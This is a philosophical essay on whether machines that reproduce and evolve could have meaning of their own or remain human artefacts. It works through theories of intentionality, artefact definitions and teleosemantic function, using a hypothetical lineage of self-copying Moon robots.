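# Would a machine that reproduces on its own have a mind of its own, or remain a human artefact?

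## What is being asked: meaning, making and reproduction

A self-reproducing machine is a machine, in hardware or software, that makes more machines of its own kind. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, traces the idea to the late 1600s and the debate over René Descartes's view that animals are machines. Opponents of that view first raised the idea as an absurdity, arguing that if animals were machines, then machines could breed. Within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), several authors were writing at length about machines that might evolve as well as breed. The first simple working systems appeared in the 1950s.

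Such machines also raise a question about minds. Ordinarily, the people who build and use a machine settle what its signals mean. A red light on a dashboard means low oil because the manufacturer decided so and drivers read it that way. But if a machine comes at the end of a long line of machines that nobody designed or asked for, there seems to be nobody to settle what its signals mean. Its states might then mean something in their own right. Or the machine might still be a human artefact, a thing people made intentionally for a purpose, though less directly than usual.

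### Aboutness

The philosophical term for meaning in this broad sense is intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example that a belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against confusing it with "intention" in the everyday sense. Intending to buy milk has aboutness, but so does remembering the milk or fearing that it has gone off.

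Intentionality, or aboutness, differs from ordinary relations between two things. People have believed in Poseidon, though nobody can sit next to him. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits beside Jones sits beside the Mad Strangler, but someone can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Dennett and Haugeland use cases like these to explain why philosophers agree on what the problem of intentionality is and on very little else. There is no accepted account of what makes a physical thing about something else, so there is no accepted test for aboutness in a machine.

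Most people have a firm intuition about where aboutness comes from. The lines on a map are about a coastline because a cartographer drew them to show it and sailors read them that way. The map has derived intentionality, because it is about something only through what someone means by it. A sailor's belief that there are rocks ahead seems different, since nobody has to read the belief for it to be about rocks. The belief has original intentionality if no other being's thoughts or purposes made it about rocks.

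Dennett and Haugeland extend the map case to machines by small steps. An encyclopedia contains information only insofar as people designed it for their own use. If its contents were put into a computer and its index were turned into a system that answers typed questions, a naive user might suppose somebody was at the other end. Yet the system would still be a tool, and its only goal, "understanding" the questions, would be one that people gave it. A chess program goes a little further, because it has states that represent the position on the board and a goal opposed to its user's, but all its meaning still seems to come from the people who wrote it and play with it.

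A second distinction is between original and intrinsic aboutness. Aboutness is original if, historically, no other mind conferred it, and intrinsic if it does not now depend on anybody's interpretation. Philosophers often write "intrinsic" where they might have written "original", and Dennett (1988), who rejects the doctrine that people have original intentionality, asks in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* whether the two are the same. Aboutness can have one property without the other. Suppose a surgeon could plant in a patient the belief that there is a bear in the garden. Once in place, the belief is about a bear whatever anyone else makes of it, so its aboutness looks intrinsic. Whether it is also original depends on whether the surgeon conferred the aboutness or merely caused a state that has it.

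The difference matters for machines that reproduce, because reproduction changes a machine's history but does not obviously change whether its states need an interpreter to have meaning.

### The standard argument from derived meaning

The intuition about maps and chess programs supports a general argument against machine minds:

1. A machine's states mean something only through the people who design it or use it.
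2. Whatever has meaning only through others is not a genuine intentional being, that is, a being whose states have original intentionality.
3. So no machine is a genuine intentional being.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, counts this argument among the most influential against the claim that computers can think. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first. That premise generalises from maps, encyclopedias and a few programs to every machine that could be built. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a "persuasive theme" but say it is not really an argument.

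According to Nanay, the usual reply is to deny the first premise. On this view, some artificial systems acquire impressive capacities without drawing on built-in routines, so it is no longer plausible that all their meaning comes from the programmer. Dennett, less commonly, grants that the intentionality of computers is derived but holds that human intentionality is derived as well.

The word "through" is also ambiguous. Nanay holds that derived intentionality must be at least partly explained by something external, but he rightly adds that such an explanation does not by itself make intentionality derived. A pupil may hold her beliefs about the French Revolution because of a good teacher, and the beliefs are still hers. For the argument to work, the first premise has to make the stronger claim that no meaning would be left if the designers and users were taken away. That does not follow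 from the fact that engineers caused a machine to be the way it is.

### Searle on man-made thinkers

John Searle is the philosopher most closely associated with the argument, but his position is narrower than its reputation suggests. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues against "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching one set of shapes with another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

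Critics replied that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand nothing. His critics need not accept this, since the man might contain a second system whose understanding he does not share. Searle thought this reply assumed what it had to prove.

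Searle's answer to whether a man-made machine could think was "obviously, yes", provided it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours, because "if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects". He thought other chemistry might also work, and that this was an empirical question, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He even held that only machines can think, since brains are machines of a special kind. But he denied that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program. He wrote that whatever intentionality computers appear to have lies in the minds of the people who program and use them.

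So Searle accepts the first premise of the standard argument for things that are nothing more than running programs, but rejects it as a claim about every artificial thing. He doesn't think being made by people prevents a machine from having a mind, so being made without them would not help it to have one. When critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, he replied that the man in the room could handle those signals too, still without knowing what any of them meant. The same reply applies if the robot uses its limbs to build a second robot. A lineage of machines would interest him only if its later members came to have physical powers like those of brains, and the interest would lie in those powers rather than in their ancestry.

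### Why reproduction looks relevant

The standard argument against machine minds is that a machine's meaning comes from the people who make and use it. Reproduction gives reason to doubt this argument because it seems to remove those people. Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?* (2024), treat this as a question of classification. A self-copying machine built by engineers is plainly an artefact. Its offspring are made by machines, much like goods from a fully automated assembly line, but it is less clear how to classify their descendants once mutation and selection have changed them. *Self-Reproducing Machines* raises the possibility that evolution might give machines inner desires and purposes, as it has given animals. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that systems designed by people generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, but that artificial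 systems which evolve might develop it.

Removing the maker does not automatically give the machine meaning of its own, though. If everyone who could read a map died, the map would be paper with lines on it and would not begin to represent the coastline on its own. Something else has to supply the meaning that the makers and users supplied, and the candidates depend on the kind of reproduction.

If a machine assembles a duplicate of itself from parts that technicians make and deliver, the technicians have still chosen what the parts are for. To copy itself without human help, the machine must also find and process its own raw materials. *Self-Reproducing Machines* points out that even then, no system is truly self-reproducing. A copy always results from a suitable structure in a suitable environment, and for a computer program that environment is hardware that people built and keep running.

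Neither of these needs to produce anything new. If a machine makes perfect copies of itself for a thousand generations, the last copy still has the first designer's plan. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the theory of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s and early 1950s, set aside crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and required that his machines be able to pass on mutations. When differences are inherited, some variants can leave more copies than others, and later machines can have features that no designer chose. The changes also have to build up. In Nanay's example of clay crystals in a pool, the fastest-growing crystal crowds out the rest, but its structure never changes. The phrase "autonomous reproduction" is best kept for copying that continues over generations without human direction and passes on differences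 between individuals.

Self-maintenance, a system's continual production and repair of the parts and processes that keep it in existence, is distinct from reproduction. A mule maintains itself for decades but is almost always sterile, while a simple computer virus copies itself and repairs nothing. Some arguments for machine minds appeal to life in general, and it is worth asking of each whether it relies on reproduction or on self-maintenance.

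### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomous" also has mixed uses. In engineering it means acting without supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) cites the usual robotics definition, the ability to run for a long period without a human operator, and treats the degree of autonomy as the developer's decision. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, but Totschnig (2019) observes in *Fully autonomous AI* that its purpose stays fixed, which is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently.

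In theoretical biology, "autonomy" can mean keeping oneself in existence. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish this "constitutive" autonomy from the merely "behavioural" kind. Their model case is autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components that regenerate the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that holds those reactions together. The robots of 2007 did not meet this standard, however well they moved around, because their existence as units did not depend on their own activity. *OpenLife* (2026) applies a looser version of the idea to agents built on language models, and counts an agent's autonomy as lifelike when its own actions contribute to its continued existence.

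Philosophers since Kant have mostly used "autonomy" to mean setting one's own ends or rules. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls this strong autonomy and contrasts it with weak autonomy, which is choosing the means to goals that someone else has supplied. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defends a different test, which is whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of the goals. Under this test, a machine can be autonomous even if its owner wrote its goals, provided the owner has given up all power to override them. If the owner can still revoke the goals, the machine is not autonomous, however long it has managed by itself.

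A program that spreads from computer to computer with small inherited changes may be autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in the other two. So if a machine reproduces autonomously, we can conclude only that it does so without a supervisor. Any further claim needs its own argument.

### The three questions

One question is whether reproduction is necessary or sufficient for intentionality. Childless people have beliefs, so if reproduction is necessary, the requirement must concern a being's ancestry, not its offspring. Reproduction also seems insufficient, since bacteria reproduce and evolve but few people credit them with beliefs.

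Another question is whether machines that reproduce stop being artefacts, or things that people made, after some number of generations. This is separate from the question about minds. If Searle is right, an artefact could think. A line of machines might also become so independent of people that nobody would call its members artefacts, yet still have no minds.

The last question is what artefact status implies. If the thousandth machine is still a human artefact, it might follow that its thinking is really somebody else's, or that somebody may own it, or neither. The being to whom a piece of thinking finally belongs can be called its ultimate cognitive subject. When an accountant works out a tax bill on a calculator, that subject is the accountant. Searle says people describe an automatic door as "knowing" when to open because "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", and his explanation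 fits the calculator too. If machine thinking is always like the calculator's, then the ultimate cognitive subject is the person who made the machine or the person using it, and the two may disagree about what an output means. But thinking does not always belong to the thinker's maker. Parents make a child and teach her arithmetic, and the sums she does are still hers. There may also be no subject at all, which is what Searle thought about adding machines left to themselves. If a machine's last human user died generations ago, the subject is either the machine, its remote designers or nobody.

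## Definitions: whether a machine built by machines is still a human artefact

### Aristotle's bed

In the second book of his *Physics*, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature, such as animals, plants and water, from products of craft, such as beds and coats. A natural thing has an inner source of change and rest. A bed has no such source of its own, and if it rots, it does so because it is wood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains that products of craft originate in the form the maker had in mind. Aristotle adds that humans come from humans, but beds do not come from beds. He borrows an example from Antiphon, an earlier thinker, who said that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood put out a shoot, wood would grow from it, not another bed.

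The remark depends on the assumption that no artefact makes another of its kind. That was true of all the furniture Aristotle knew, but the definition of a bed does not rule out one that builds beds. The French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle made the same assumption in 1683, when he wrote that two watches could lie side by side all their lives without producing a third. The assumption had weakened by 1769, when Denis Diderot wrote a dialogue in which a speaker imagines a harpsichord that can feed itself and give birth to little harpsichords. *Animals and Machines*, the second chapter of the history that opens with *Self-Reproducing Machines*, suggests that this dialogue was the first published defence of the idea that a machine could reproduce.

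Suppose engineers build a robot that mines ore on the Moon and uses the ore to build more robots like itself. The later robots come from robots, and they reproduce as robots because copying is part of their design, whereas Antiphon's bed sprouts only as wood. They therefore look natural by the test of the inner source.

Aristotle could resist this. He believed that the human species had always existed, so there was never a first human whose form came from somewhere else, whereas the robots' line starts with an engineer's drawing. If that difference is what matters, the real test is where a thing's form comes from, and breeding, the subject of the remark about beds, is only a usual sign of it. Aristotle didn't have to choose between the two tests, because nothing he knew of both bred and had an inventor.

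### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English clergyman, thought origin was what counted. His *Natural Theology* (1802) argues that someone who finds a watch on a heath will infer a watchmaker from the way its parts work together. Paley then supposes that the watch contains a mould, or a set of lathes and files, with which it makes another watch like itself. He thought this discovery would strengthen the inference, because the finder would admire the design more and credit its maker with greater skill.

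Paley argues that even if each watch came from an earlier one, every watch in the series would still need a designer, however long the series. He says the parent watch is not that designer, and compares it to a stream that drives a mill. We can loosely say that the stream grinds the corn, but not that it built the mill.

This is a good argument for exact copies. If a Moon robot makes a perfect duplicate, the arrangement of the duplicate's parts comes entirely from the engineers' plan, not from any ingenuity in the parent. But *Animals and Machines* points out that Paley considered only exact copies. He came close to seeing the alternative. He granted that if the need for a designer shrank at each step back through the series, a long enough series might eliminate it, and he said such reasoning would work only in that case. He saw no sign of the need shrinking in his watches. Fifty-seven years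 later, Darwin described a process that could make it shrink.

Paley's argument is also about evidence that there was a designer, and nobody doubts that the Moon robots had one. The question is how much of a later robot that designer explains. Suppose copying errors produce a gripping arm, and the arm spreads because robots that have it collect more ore. The engineers' work explains why the line of robots exists at all, but not why later robots have the arm.

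Paley's watch is also difficult to use as grounds for classing every later robot as an artefact, because Paley meant the argument to cover animals as well. To separate robots from animals, one has to appeal to history, since only the robots had engineers. Kant, writing in 1790, had appealed instead to what things can do, since a watch neither produces other watches nor repairs itself. *Organism and Artifact?* discusses "Paley organisms", living systems that come from intelligent design rather than natural selection, which synthetic biology might one day produce. A Paley organism could match a wild bacterium in every part and differ from it only in its ancestry.

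### Machines by descent

Schulz and Hastings build ancestry into their definitions. They were responding to Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, whose book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and they complained that the book's glossary omits the words "machine" and "artificial". They offer three definitions:

- An artefact is a material or informational thing that results from engineering, in which an intelligent being carries out a plan in pursuit of a goal. A canoe and a lullaby both qualify.
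- A machine is a material thing with many specialised parts, each with its own function. It uses energy when it runs, serves a specific purpose, and either is an artefact or "has evolved from an artefact".
- An evolutionary machine is the offspring of a line of machines that has gone through replication, mutation and survival in some environment.

Under these definitions, a machine's descendants are also machines, but they are not necessarily artefacts. For example, a Moon robot whose ancestors accumulated copying errors for ten thousand generations would not be an artefact, because no intelligent being planned it. It would still be a machine, because it evolved from an artefact.

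Schulz and Hastings then apply the definitions to humans. In their story, a civilisation of inorganic beings arises somewhere in the galaxy in an earlier epoch. Its engineers learn organic chemistry, much as ours learned metallurgy, and eventually build simple microbes that copy and modify themselves. Some microbes drift through space in frozen matter, land on the early Earth and become the ancestors of all life here. Schulz and Hastings think this is highly improbable, but they argue that humans would be machines if it had happened, or if a creator had made humans directly.

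If astronomers found proof of the story, we would learn that we had been machines all along, but nothing about our bodies or thoughts would have changed. Hardly anyone would conclude that our beliefs had meaning only because of the inorganic engineers. So the fact that something is a machine in this hereditary sense is no reason to deny that it has a mind.

The requirement that a machine serve a specific purpose is also unclear. It is hard to say what purpose humans serve in the story. If each individual must serve a purpose, humans may not be machines after all, and neither may Moon robots whose owners have died out. If only the first ancestor must have served one, the requirement adds nothing to the clause about ancestry. A machine must also be material, so a self-copying computer program is an informational artefact, not a machine, and evolving programs fall outside the definition of an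 evolutionary machine.

### Could a machine evolve?

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the evolving machines in these stories cannot exist. They say that a machine always remains a machine and cannot have evolutionary properties, because engineers build it from a model with a constant phase space.

A phase space is the set of all the states a system can be in, with one dimension for each quantity needed to specify the state. A simple pendulum needs two, its angle and its speed, so each of its states is a point on a plane. A phase space is constant if the list of quantities never changes. Evolution seems to change the list. Before there were wings, no description of animal life needed to include wingspan. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can build only what they can model, that engineers' models always have a fixed list of quantities, and that evolving systems don't have a fixed list.

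The trouble is that a real machine can be affected by things its model leaves out. Engineers may leave cosmic rays out of their model of a Moon robot, but the rays will still hit the robot and corrupt its stored plan. Landgrebe and Smith admit that machines do not always behave as intended, and they say that a nuclear reactor, whose behaviour engineers can normally predict, becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. An unsupervised population of robots that copies itself with errors looks out of control in the same way.

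Even a constant phase space would not prevent evolution. A computer with a fixed memory has a fixed set of possible states, yet programmers have watched self-copying programs evolve inside such computers. The new quantities, such as how far one program exploits another, describe patterns in the memory. Wingspan likewise describes a pattern among atoms, and describing the atoms themselves required no new quantities when birds evolved.

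Landgrebe and Smith could insist that whatever departs from its engineers' model is no longer a machine. That would make their claim true by definition, but the robots' descendants could still exist, whatever we called them.

They also claim more generally that an engineered system like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before. That claim became untenable in 2026, when AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had long been open. Those proofs do not show that machines can reproduce, but they remove a general reason for thinking that what engineers build can never go beyond what they foresaw.

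The practical obstacle is more serious. Schulz and Hastings concede that it is hard to imagine machines taking over the whole production of integrated circuits and their materials. This difficulty is a reason to think evolving hardware is far off, but it does not establish Landgrebe and Smith's claim that such hardware is impossible.

### What the maker had in mind

Most philosophers who define artefacts look to the maker's intentions. Risto Hilpinen's older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Artifact* (1999), defines an artefact as an object that has an author, whose intention to make a certain kind of thing determines the object's existence and some of its properties. Authorship comes in degrees. Hilpinen cites the thirteenth-century philosopher St Bonaventure, who distinguished a scribe who only copies a book from a compiler, a commentator and a true author. The scribe is the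 author of the new copy but contributes nothing to the text.

A robot that duplicates itself contributes as little to the design as a scribe does to the text he copies. But a scribe intends to make a copy, and the robot may not intend anything. If not, either the engineers are the duplicate's authors, or it has no author and is not an artefact.

Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, gives a reason to trace authorship back to the engineers. He holds that a thing is an artefact of some kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a thing of that kind. He argues that frozen yoghurt made in an automated factory meets this condition, even if no person intends anything while the machines measure, heat, mix and cool it, because the factory's designers intended to make frozen yoghurt and built the factory to do so. He also discusses Hilary Kornblith's example of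 Harry, who assembles carabiners all day without knowing what they are for. The carabiners depend on the designer's intention rather than Harry's, and the robots that a parent robot builds likewise depend on the intention of the engineers who designed it.

Not every intention in a thing's history makes it an artefact, though. Someone who plants an acorn on purpose helps to cause an oak, but the oak is not an artefact. Juvshik requires an intention to make that kind of thing. By this test, the number of robot generations doesn't matter in itself, and neither does the death of the engineers, since artefacts often outlive their makers. An exact copy in the thousandth generation is as much an artefact as one in the second, but a robot of a kind that nobody intended is not an artefact, however early it appears.

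Amie Thomasson's definition, which the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, is stricter. The maker must have a substantive concept of the kind of thing being made, and if there were earlier makers, that concept must largely match theirs. The maker must also largely succeed in making something that fits the concept. "Largely" allows for small defects, so a robot with one slightly bent leg still fits the engineers' concept of a mining robot.

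Helena Siipi's definition of an artefact is the most useful for things that breed, because she designed it for living things. In *Artefacts and Living Artefacts*, Siipi (2003) sets two conditions. The first is that people intentionally brought the thing into existence by intentionally giving it certain properties, as a carpenter brings a chair into existence by shaping it. Siipi argues that a baby is not an artefact, even if her parents have her on purpose and then feed and teach her on purpose, because having her and shaping her are separate activities. The second condition is that those properties gave the thing new functions, which its raw materials lacked.

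Siipi tests the conditions on genetically modified organisms. Engineers make a new artefact if they alter corn so that eating it lowers cholesterol, but not if they alter it to grow faster, because people still use the faster-growing corn for the same things as before. The "oncomouse", which scientists altered to develop tumours readily so that it can serve as a model of cancer, is also a new artefact. All these organisms reproduce, but Siipi classifies the type of plant or animal, so an oncomouse born to another oncomouse is still an artefact. The same reasoning applies to exact copies of a robot.

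Copying errors are different, because Siipi excludes side effects, even ones the maker fully expects. Her example is the sawdust a carpenter produces while making a chair. According to Schulz and Hastings, engineers who plan self-replicating machines for use in space anticipate that the machines might diverge through evolution, but treat this as a risk to be prevented. On Siipi's account, the new features of a diverging robot would be side effects, like sawdust, though the engineers would have tried harder to avoid them.

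But suppose the engineers want the robots to diverge, and release them in the hope that they will evolve into better miners. Juvshik discusses a similar case, a program that teaches itself to make frozen yoghurt. One of his suggestions is that the programmer resembles an inventor who relies on a chancy process. That seems right for robots that do become better miners, since the engineers wanted that result, but it doesn't cover a descendant that no longer mines. The same robot, with the same parts and ancestors, could therefore be an artefact or not depending on what some engineers hoped for centuries earlier.

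Some philosophers will take this as a sign that the definitions rely too heavily on intentions. Koslicki (2018) objects in *Artifacts* that Thomasson, Simon Evnine and Lynne Rudder Baker exaggerate the creative power of human intentions. The objection has some force here, because the engineers' hopes can affect a distant robot only through the plan that the robots copy. If the plan would have been the same whatever the engineers hoped for, it is odd that their hopes should determine what the robot is.

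### Baker on the fading line

Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, agrees that artefacts depend on intentions, so that nothing would be a carburettor in a world without intentional activity. She denies that this makes carburettors any less real. Aristotle doubted whether artefacts were full substances, and some recent philosophers have held that there are no artefacts at all, only particles in various arrangements. Baker's counterexample is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Particles changed places, but she insists that an object also went out of existence.

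She also thinks the line between artefacts and natural objects is fading, and she called one of her papers *The Shrinking Difference Between Artifacts and Natural Objects*. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she is suspicious of the distinction because technologies such as genetic engineering blur it and because the people who make artefacts are themselves part of nature. The point about genetic engineering is the better one. An engineered bacterium has both a designer and a long natural ancestry, so it has to be classed as both an artefact and a natural object, or as neither. It is less clear what follows from people being part of nature. Carpenters and landslides are both part of nature, but only carpenters work to a plan, and the distinction was meant to capture that difference.

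Other philosophers defend a sharp distinction between artefacts and natural things. Katz holds that the two differ essentially and that we evaluate artefacts only by their use to us. Christopher Preston (2008), in *Synthetic Biology*, bases the distinction on descent with modification, the core of Darwin's theory. He regards organisms with genomes that scientists build from scratch as a new sort of artefact, because they have no causal connection to the history of evolution. The Moon robots do not fit this distinction well, because the later ones descend with modification from robots that people designed.

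Baker's claim that artefacts are fully real does not depend on her claim that the distinction between artefacts and natural objects is fading, and it matters more here. If she is right, a robot is no less real for being an artefact, and it would not become a higher kind of being if it stopped being one. Whether it has a mind is a separate question.

### One lineage, several verdicts

The table applies each definition to four of the Moon robots. The engineers built the first in their workshop. The second is an exact copy made by another robot. The third has a longer arm than the engineers planned, because of copying errors, but it still mines ore. The fourth belongs to a new kind that no longer mines and lives by stripping metal from other robots. The engineers wanted only miners, with no variation.

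| Definition | First robot | Exact copy | Changed by copying errors | New kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: a product of craft | Yes | Unclear: it comes from its own kind, but its form began in an engineer's mind | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably not: no engineer had its form in mind |
| Schulz and Hastings: artefact | Yes | Yes, if the parent counts as the engineers' tool | Doubtful: nobody planned the longer arm | No |
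| Schulz and Hastings: machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an ancestor's purpose is enough |
| Landgrebe and Smith: machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, a faulty one | Cannot exist |
| Hilpinen: artefact | Yes | Yes, with the engineers as authors | Yes, though the longer arm has no author | No |
| Thomasson: artefact of a given kind | Yes | Yes, if the engineers' indirect intention counts | Yes, while it largely fits their concept | No |
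| Siipi: artefact | Yes | Yes | Probably, with the longer arm as a side effect | No |
| Baker: artefact | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if the arm works badly | No, unless someone gives it a function |

No definition specifies the generation at which the robots stop being artefacts. Small changes accumulate, so some robots will be neither clearly miners nor clearly something else. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this the continuum problem and gives a much simpler example. People who walk from the kitchen to the vegetable garden every day wear a path without meaning to. It is hard to say whether the path becomes an artefact when they notice it, approve of it, or start to sweep it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes that "artefact" is useless as a theoretical term, which goes too far, because the first robot and the metal-stripper differ plainly in how much of them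 the engineers intended. But a law or moral rule that depended on artefact status would need a boundary that somebody had chosen.

An object can also regain artefact status. Juvshik holds that people can make an artefact by appropriation, without altering the object, as when someone takes home a piece of driftwood to use as a wine rack. If miners captured the metal-strippers and used them to clear scrap, the robots would become artefacts again, though nothing inside them had changed.

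The robots might supply the missing intention themselves. Hilpinen allows non-human authors, such as Betty, a New Caledonian crow that bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Juvshik says that if an AI were a genuine agent and intended to make a car, it would supply the intention that the car needs. By the same reasoning, a robot that intended to build its offspring would be their author, and they would be its artefacts rather than a human's. We would therefore have to know whether the earlier robots had intentions before we could say whose artefacts the later ones are, if anyone's.

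## Theories of function: whether copying and selection give a machine purposes of its own

To be the makers of their offspring, robots would need intentions, and it isn't obvious where they could get them. Teleosemantic theories explain intentions, and the capacity to be about something in general, in terms of the simpler idea of a part's function, as when we say that a heart is for pumping blood. Most of these theories hold that a part gets its function from its ancestry. They give the strongest reason to think that reproduction matters to minds, because they treat it as a source of purposes and not merely as a way to produce machines without a human maker.

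Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why anyone would look for meaning in functions. An English sentence means what it does because speakers connect it with a certain thought. If that thought also needed an interpreter, we would need a further thought to interpret it, and so on. The regress stops if a creature can interpret a signal by acting on it instead of thinking about it. This requires a difference between actions that suit the signal and actions that don't, which functions are meant to supply.

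### From copying to purpose

The philosopher Ruth Millikan worked out the best-known theory of this kind in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Its central notion is the "proper function", where "proper" has its old sense of "one's own". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a short definition. Leaving aside a clause for things without ancestors, a thing has the function of doing F if three things are true:

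1. It is a copy of earlier things, or a copy of a copy.
2. Those earlier things did F, partly because of features that the copy shares with them.
3. The copy exists partly because they did F.

A baby's heart is a copy, by way of genes, of her ancestors' hearts. Their hearts could pump blood because of their muscle and valves, and without the pumping the baby would not exist, so pumping is what her heart is for. Her ancestors' hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise did nothing to bring her about, so making it is not a function of her heart.

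Because the definition depends on a thing's history, a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping, and a broken can opener is still a can opener, but driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar. Millikan thinks that accounts based on what a thing can do now have trouble with such cases. Her main example is Robert Cummins's account, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system. On that account, clouds have the function of making rain because they do so in the water cycle, but a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping. Millikan agrees that Cummins's notion is useful for explaining how a system works, but it leaves out purpose, which a thing can have without fulfilling it.

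She also accepts the awkward consequence that an exact double of a person, formed by accident like the "Swampman" of later debates, would have no functions.

### From purpose to meaning

Millikan applies functions to signs by looking at the user of the sign. *Introduction* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013), the opening chapter of a book on her work, illustrates this with beavers. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and the others flee. Slapping and fleeing have lasted because, often enough, there was danger and the fleeing beavers escaped it. The slap means danger because danger is the condition under which fleeing serves its purpose. Beavers also need oxygen to flee, but the slap does not mean oxygen, because when and where beavers slap varies with danger and not with the oxygen supply.

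A beaver may slap its tail at a floating log. The slap still means danger, because its meaning comes from the earlier occasions that explain why beavers slap and flee. There is no danger this time, so the slap is false, and the theory can explain why. A simpler theory, that a sign means whatever causes it, cannot explain such errors, because the slap would then mean "danger or a log" and could never be false.

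Papineau's general version of the idea is that if a system responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and has the function of achieving an end E, then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Suppose the Moon robots' chargers carry lamps, and each robot has a light detector connected to its wheels. R is the detector's signal, B is driving towards the light, E is a full battery, and C is that there is a charger at the light. If a robot drives towards a sunlit rock, its signal is false, whether or not an engineer reads it. But this assumes that the steering system has a function of its own, which nothing so far has given it.

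A signal can keep its meaning even if it is usually false. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give their eagle alarm at the slightest excuse, so that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. The habit is still useful, because looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call still means "eagle", because it was worth having only because of real eagles. A false belief can also lead to a successful action. A thirsty monkey may set off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and find a pool to drink from on the way.

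### Assigned and natural functions

Fred Dretske, another philosopher in this tradition, started his account of representation from information. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors can ring it. If squirrels start to ring doorbells, the sound no longer indicates a visitor, so a state cannot indicate something falsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, to allow for error, Dretske said a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can misrepresent because it keeps that function even when it fails to perform it.

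It then matters where the function comes from. Dretske contrasted functions that people assign with natural functions, which a thing has whatever anyone thinks about it. The oil light on a dashboard has an assigned function, and it would have had a different one if the manufacturer had connected the same bulb to the handbrake. Dretske's candidate for a natural function was that of the tiny magnets inside some ocean bacteria. Oxygen-rich water kills these bacteria, and the magnets align with the Earth's field and so steer them down into mud with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above the bacteria can lead them up to their deaths, which looks like a natural case of error because nobody decided what the magnets inside them were for.

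Dennett quotes Dretske as siding with Searle on computers and saying that even the most sophisticated "lack something that is essential". But the contrast between assigned and natural functions rules out only meaning that depends on what somebody decided. A machine could have natural functions if a process other than human decision gave them to it, and for Dretske that process could be learning as well as evolution. Selection among robots that copy themselves is the obvious candidate here.

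### A population of robots

Suppose there are 1,000 Moon robots, and half of them carry the light detector. The robots wear out after each copying cycle. Carriers recharge more reliably, so each leaves 1.2 copies on average, while each of the others leaves 1.0. After one cycle there are 600 carriers and 500 others. After *n* cycles the carriers' share is

1.2ⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + 1.0ⁿ)

which comes to about 71% after five cycles and 86% after ten, when there are roughly 3,100 carriers and still 500 others. Now suppose that both types leave 1.2 copies. After ten cycles there are about 3,100 of each. The population has grown sixfold, but the carriers' share is still 50%, and it would stay there however long the growth went on.

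A rising share does not prove that the detector caused the rise, since the carriers might all work in a crater with more chargers. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, compares such cases to a contest in which one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, so the contest doesn't show who is stronger. The detector might also have helped the robots only by making them heavier. A polar bear that inherits a warm coat also inherits a heavy one, but only the warmth helped the bears to survive, so there was selection for warmth and not for weight.

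Buller's main point is that philosophers had conflated two historical theories of function, which he calls strong and weak. Both require that a part be hereditary and that it helped its owners' ancestors survive or reproduce by having a certain effect. The strong theory also requires selection, meaning that this effect must at some time have made the part's owners do better than owners of rival variants in the same environment. The weak theory requires no rivals, only that the part's past performance helps explain why copies of it exist now.

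In the population where carriers rise to 86%, the detector has the function of finding chargers on both theories, provided that finding chargers caused the rise. In the population that stays at 50%, the two types could be copying equally for either of two reasons. The detector's wires might be connected to nothing, in which case it has no function on either theory, even after a million copies. Or it might guide its carriers to chargers while the other robots find them equally well by touch. Then it has a function on the weak theory, since carriers could not have copied themselves without it, but not on the strong theory, since it gave them no advantage over their rivals. The two theories also disagree if every robot has always had a working detector.

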